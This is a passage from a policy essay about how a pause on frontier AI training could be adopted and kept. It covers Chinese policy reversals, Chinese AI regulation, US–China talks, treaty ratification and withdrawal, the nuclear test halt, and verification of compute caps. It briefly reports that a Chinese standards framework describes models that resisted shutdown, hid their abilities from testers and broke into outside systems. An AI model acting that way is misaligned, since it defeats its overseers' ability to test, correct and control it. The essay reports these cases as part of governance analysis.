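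The one-child policy survived another decade, partly because a large organisation depended on it. The family planning commission employed around half a million people, and local governments collected fines from parents. The commission had no veto, but it supplied much of the information the leaders relied on. In March 2013 the government merged the commission into the health ministry, and eight months later the Party announced the first major relaxation. An agency that enforced an AI pause could entrench the pause in the same way.

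Zero-COVID, the policy of stamping out every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, ended very differently. Xi defended it at the Party congress in October 2022. Protests spread through several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. Another article in The Diplomat (2022) argues that Xi probably did not decide this alone, since the other six members of the Standing Committee would have advised him on such a large change. Foreigners could not tell at the time whether he had decided alone, and it made no practical difference to them.

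The government had not prepared for the reversal. Many old people had not had enough vaccine doses, and hospitals filled up within weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated almost 1.9 million excess deaths in the first two months. If an AI pause ended this way, training might restart before anyone had written the safety rules that the pause was supposed to allow time for.

The same political system kept the one-child policy for decades and dropped zero-COVID after about three years, so the number of veto players cannot explain the difference. The one-child policy harmed families, and the harm built up slowly, while zero-COVID damaged the whole economy at once and set off street protests. The losses from an AI pause could follow either pattern. Chinese leaders might hardly notice what they were giving up if American companies stopped too, but they would see it the same day if an American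 company announced a breakthrough.

### The controls China already has

Since March 2022, companies have had to register many of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The EU took more than three years to get the AI Act into force.

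The rules became much milder in those four months. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies co-signed the final version, including those responsible for economic planning, industry and science. Under the draft, developers had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Under the final rules, they must take "effective measures" to improve the data, and there is no deadline for retraining. The final rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. This fits the theory of fragmented authoritarianism well, because the regulator had the leaders' support for some control, and the agencies that wanted growth bargained over how much.

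A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register the model. Most of the assessment concerns content. Under a 2024 standard, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions. They also ask it at least 500 questions that it should not answer, and it must refuse 95% of them. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, adds that the rules do not cover changes made after release.

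In China, unlike in the EU, a public chatbot stays off the market by default until the CAC accepts it. This default matters for an AI pause because the CAC could use it to freeze new chatbots without a new law or even an announcement, as the propaganda department did with games. Unreleased models are exempt, however, so a freeze would limit release but not training.

Recent measures deal more with what AI systems do. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which say that developers should be able to detect and block improper behaviour and that users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an article in The Straits Times. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China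 #26* that a state think tank added deception and loss of control to its model tests in February.

Many of these steps are voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI but created no new legal requirements. China still has no general AI law, though the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Such companies would probably obey a clear order to stop, but they are unlikely to ask for one, as some of their American rivals have.

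### What Chinese leaders and scientists want

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more openly than they did a few years ago. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". He added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control, China News Service reported. In the same speech, he encouraged open-source AI and faster innovation.

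The best statement of official thinking is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. It also describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke into outside systems, and it wants research into common rules for catastrophic risks. Yet it calls promoting innovation the first priority. The framework is not binding, though the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television that regulators can judge companies against it.

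That same month, Beijing responded coldly to Amodei's proposal to slow down. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had combined his appeal for cooperation with support for chip export controls and for keeping democracies ahead, so Chinese officials had reason to suspect that the slowdown was meant mainly for them. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and Beijing than people assume. He seems right about the risks that both describe, but Amodei and Beijing disagree about slowing down.

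In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what *Qiushi* warned about.

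Senior scientists who advise the government mostly oppose a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December, Gao Wen, who sits on the national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who directs a state institute on AI strategy, wanted the pace of development to depend on evidence and the market, and wanted incident reporting to be compulsory. But Kanchwala also reports, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those restrictions resemble a ban on runaway self-improvement, the narrower of the two AI pauses, which may therefore have a better chance in China than a training cap.

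A minority goes further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily ran the interview in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Zeng also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many such statements, but the institute wants a worldwide halt and was looking for encouragement. Chinese state media still give Zeng a platform, which they would not do if the leadership considered the idea dangerous.

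Others dismiss the fear. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party magazine, that panic about machines replacing people comes from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. He sees AI as a new tool of production and thinks China's main weakness is its dependence on foreign training chips. The new Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, promotes AI throughout the economy.

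The leadership's ideal point is probably around 2 or 3 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of AI limits. Chinese leaders accept controls on products and might accept a limit on self-improving systems, but they do not want a cap on training.

### Would others believe it?

China could probably impose a training cap faster than any other country with frontier developers. The US President can restrict access to a model just as quickly, as happened to Anthropic in June, but he has no clear power to stop training. Xi would face no filibuster or independent court. His officials could begin by calling perhaps a dozen companies, which would have little choice but to comply.

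Enforcement would be easier than for Bitcoin mining, at least at first. A miner can run a few hundred machines in a shed, while a frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips working closely together, which China is short of. But smaller clusters could exceed a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a domestic ban would have to cover. Acting quickly would help only if the leadership recognised the danger in time. Su thinks China's central control could help it respond to an AI disaster, but Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either Beijing or Washington is ready for a real loss of control.

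Foreign governments have good reason to expect China's ban on implanting edited embryos to last, because no powerful group there wants it to end. They could believe in a Chinese AI pause for the same reason if they were convinced that the Party saw advanced AI as a threat to its own rule. The pause could then outlast an American one, which a new president or Congress might undermine within months.

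Other governments could not rely on a promise to keep the pause. Xi publicly committed himself to zero-COVID and abandoned it within two months. Putting the pause into a statute would add little protection, since the same leadership controls the legislature. A statute would make an open repeal visible, whereas outsiders had to infer the beginning and end of the game freezes from missing approval lists. But the government could stop enforcing the law without telling anyone, or exempt a military project. Other governments would need ways to check compliance, which is a problem for international agreements.

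Xi turned 73 in June 2026, and the next Party congress is due in the autumn of 2027. He has no obvious successor, and he has weakened the norms that once made successions somewhat predictable. A two-year pause might need only Xi's continued support, but one that lasted for decades would also depend on unknown successors, each of whom could end it as easily as he had begun it.

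## Pauses agreed between states

When China closed its Bitcoin mines in 2021, much of the mining moved abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the American share of worldwide mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. People move too. In 2001, while President Bush was deciding whether to fund embryonic stem cell research, Roger Pedersen, a leading scientist in the field, left California for Cambridge in England.

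A country that pauses AI alone would risk both kinds of loss, and its rivals' continued progress would weaken the pause at home even if nobody moved. A senator who wants a cap at 1 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale while China trains freely will accept nothing above 2. If China adopted the same cap, her ideal point might rise to 4, and she would accept anything up to 8. If China then cheated, she would probably return to 1 and want the cap weakened. Whether a pause keeps its defenders therefore depends partly on what other governments do.

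### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at the other, needs approval from whoever can block the deal at home, such as legislators, ministries or the army. These domestic players can only accept or reject the deal, because any change would reopen the talks abroad. Putnam calls the set of deals they would approve a country's win-set, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

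Suppose inspectors' access to AI data centres is scored from 0, meaning none, to 10, which includes the weights of every model. China's leaders will accept anything up to 5. In the US Senate, a deal needs a score of at least 3 to win 51 votes and at least 6 to win 67. If a simple majority were enough, the negotiators could settle anywhere from 3 to 5. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and China's leaders won't accept a 6, so no treaty is possible.

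If the 67th senator's minimum were only 4, a treaty could pass, but it would have to fall between 4 and 5. The Americans would then get stricter inspections because of the two-thirds rule. Putnam credits this idea to Thomas Schelling and illustrates it with the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when the US Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that 67 senators had to accept the result. The Senate approved the two treaties with 68 votes each.

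Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In a voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but chooses not to. In an involuntary defection, a leader promises something in good faith but cannot get it approved. Veto players make involuntary defection more likely, and Putnam thinks this is why other countries are wary of negotiating with the United States. Once veto players have approved a deal, they make voluntary defection harder, but only if leaving it also needs their consent.

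An agreement with another country can also help a domestic minority get its policy adopted. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra economic stimulus worth 1% of its national product, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices, which Congress had resisted. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already supported its policy, but that probably neither policy would have been adopted without the summit. The governments kept nearly all of their promises. Washington and Beijing both contain such minorities on AI. Senator Slotkin wants an immediate pause, and Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government, would accept limits on systems that rewrite their own goals. An offer from the other country might help either of them more than another year of domestic argument.

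### Veto players and trade agreements

Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, tested whether veto players prevent agreements. In their model, which extends Tsebelis's core to two countries, the countries can agree only if the status quo lies outside the range of all their veto players' ideal points. If the status quo and the ideal points fall at random on a line, and the two countries have *n* veto players between them, the status quo is equally likely to take any of *n* + 1 places in the order. Only the first and last places permit a deal, so the probability of a deal is 2/(*n* + 1). That gives 2/3 when each country has one veto player and 2/7 when each has three.

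Mansfield and colleagues then studied real trade agreements among 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, using about 340,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries. They measured veto players with Henisz's score of political constraints and controlled for trade, distance, alliances, democracy and several other influences. Raising one country's score from the average, about 0.18, to the highest in the data, about 0.7, cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than half. Raising both countries' scores by the same amount cut it by more than three quarters. Democracies joined more agreements than dictatorships with the same score, so the obstacle was the number of vetoes and not democracy itself.

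The study records only the year countries join an agreement, so it cannot show whether veto players make agreements last. Trade agreements also differ from an AI pause in that exporters campaign for them, expecting to profit.

Research on whether democracies keep their promises better than autocracies is mostly about military alliances, and its findings conflict. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a promise is more credible when the legislature takes part in making it. Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely to abandon their allies in war, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that they were more likely to. In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies become more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relies on different supporters from the old one, but democracies do not. If this also holds for agreements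 to pause AI, a foreign government should worry more about who succeeds Xi than about the next American election, though American practice on leaving treaties is a reason to doubt that it holds.

### Joining and leaving

American presidents have left several treaties without asking the Senate, which had approved them. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who holds the power to withdraw. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020. Each of these three withdrawals required six months' notice. Congress had demanded 120 days' warning before the administration gave notice on Open Skies, but the administration ignored that demand.

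| | Who must agree to join | Who must agree to leave |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | President alone, in practice |
| United States, by executive agreement | President | President |
| European Union | Commission, Council and Parliament, sometimes every member state | Commission, Council and Parliament, in practice |
| China | Party leadership, through the legislature's standing committee | The same |

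An AI treaty would therefore be hard for the United States to join and easy to leave. An executive agreement is easy both to join and to leave. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement in 2016, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Chatham House lists such withdrawals among the reasons international institutions have weakened.

If Congress passed a domestic law to carry out the treaty, the training cap in that law would stay in force after a president withdrew, until Congress repealed it. Congress could also make withdrawal itself harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law, though no court has ruled on whether that restriction is constitutional.

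The EU is slow both to join agreements and to leave them. If an agreement covers powers that member states have kept, all 27 must usually ratify it, and some need the consent of regional parliaments. In October 2016, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up a trade agreement with Canada for the whole EU. An AI treaty would affect national security, so it would probably need national ratification too. The EU took almost two years to leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, after the Commission proposed leaving in July 2023.

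In China, the same leadership decides whether to join or leave a treaty. It can also stay in a treaty and disregard it. China belongs to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

### Thirty-four years without an American nuclear test

The United States last exploded a nuclear device on 23 September 1992. Days later, the first President Bush signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a nine-month halt in testing. He disliked the halt, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The law allowed up to 15 more tests before October 1996 and none afterwards, unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

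The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. It received 48 votes in favor, 19 short of the required two-thirds, and 51 against. The testing ban in the 1992 law had already lapsed because India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Since then, presidents have been able to resume testing without a new law if they had the funding, but none has done so.

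The restraint on nuclear testing lasted mainly because it suited the United States, the country that could most easily have ended it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so a worldwide halt preserved an American lead in knowledge. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

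The weapons laboratories might have campaigned for more tests, but Congress gave them supercomputers and a giant laser to study ageing warheads without exploding them. The laboratories' directors have reported every year that the arsenal does not need a test. The halt in testing created well-funded work that depended on it, which is the kind of policy feedback Pierson described. A worldwide network of seismic stations also made large secret tests nearly impossible, so each government could see that the others were not conducting them.

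On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi in South Korea, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to test US nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, while President Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russian tests.

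Eleven months later, the agency responsible for American warheads set off an underground blast in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and aimed to get better at detecting small nuclear tests abroad (NNSA, 2026). According to Trevithick (2026), the experiment imitated a method of muffling the shock that China is alleged to use for secret tests. Thirteen months after Trump's statement, the American halt still holds.

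An informal halt can outlast many treaties, but the conditions for the halt in nuclear testing were unusually good. No company depended on nuclear tests for its revenue, and the weapons laboratories could do much of their work without them. AI developers have no comparable substitute for training, since they train the next model both as an experiment and as a product to sell.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests how a country that is behind in AI would respond to a proposed pause. France and China each finished a last series of nuclear tests in 1996 before signing the treaty. Chinese AI developers are some months behind, and a training cap would keep them there. Their government would have good reason to refuse a pause, or to delay it until they had finished one more large training run.

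### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

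US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks involve no commitment to slow development.

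Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

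None of this needed the Senate's approval or restricts a developer. Putnam expects a country's win-set to be small when the country would lose little by having no agreement, and both governments seem to believe they would lose little. A serious accident could change their minds. Chatham House thinks that lasting rules for AI may emerge only from a crisis. After an accident, the incident channel would be useful because each government could learn what had happened without relying on the other side's press.

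### What inspectors would have to see

Some people outside government have already drafted agreements. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a conditional treaty. Countries would sign it now but would have to stop dangerous training only once their AI safety institutes judged a loss of control to be close. That should be easier to ratify, but it leaves the hardest decision to the institutes, whose directors answer to governments that may not want to stop.

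A treaty to pause AI training would need a way to check compliance. Seismometers in other countries can detect most nuclear tests, but a training run produces no seismic waves. Inspectors would have to find the chips, check what they were computing and make sure that none had been hidden.

Even a small number of hidden chips would matter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in training. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 79 years. A thousand chips would finish in a month. A hundred would finish in under ten months and use less electricity than a large supermarket. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about five years for such a run.

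Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to inspect AI training chips. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts to check whether the record matched the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that few could disappear. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) list six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Some of the hardware still needs years of development.

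Politics may be a larger obstacle than engineering. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. It also says the United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. American companies would guard their secrets just as closely. Shavit's method is meant to limit what inspectors learn, but a government that fears espionage might not trust the equipment.

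States have dropped such objections before. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. But they checked for a few types of large missile, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation.

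### The countries that supply the chip makers

Countries without frontier developers could help enforce a pause by controlling supplies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines used to make these chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. Acting together, these countries could refuse new equipment to any state that stayed outside an AI treaty.

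The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated before. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments followed the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Both used powers they already had, so they acted quickly, and a later government could drop the restrictions just as quickly.

This leverage works slowly. Chips already in data centres would run for years, so an embargo would limit growth in computing capacity long before it stopped a training run. It would also work better against China than against the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which give the US government a say over their export.

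The United States is also using up some of its leverage as it competes with China. A country that already cannot buy the best chips has little to lose by staying outside a treaty, and more reason to make its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that China is probably many years behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells.

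Washington could instead offer chips as a reward for accepting a verified cap, much as the Caution and Security parties traded a cap for export controls. The chips would have to stay in monitored data centres, or the reward would make cheating easier. But Chatham House describes Pax Silica, the main American-led supply-chain group, as an exchange of economic benefits, and finds that middle powers worry more about access to AI than about strict rules.

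### Treaties and determined rivals

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty to pause AI would fail because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when that treaty began, and four more have acquired them since. On this view, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and no treaty stopped Pakistan or North Korea from building their own. The article adds that no sensible leader would give up the tools to defend against hackers, who already use freely available AI models.

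Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature. North Korea is the only member that left and built weapons, and inspectors had noticed gaps in its account of its nuclear material a decade before it withdrew. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after joining, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in them join most readily.

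The Free Beacon is probably right to credit much of the result to American protection. That is a reason to back a treaty with power, and chip supplies could provide some of it. The Free Beacon's point about hacking is weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which leaves existing models in use, including those that defend computer systems. Defenders would be at a disadvantage only if a rival secretly trained a stronger model.

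The objection is most convincing when it considers the harm a single failure could do. Four new nuclear powers in more than fifty years did not lead to a nuclear war. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, one successful secret project could cause a disaster, so an AI treaty would have to work better than the NPT. Inspectors had years to notice North Korea's programme, but at the proposed cap they would have less than ten months to find a hundred hidden chips before the first forbidden model was ready. Better training methods would shorten that time every year.
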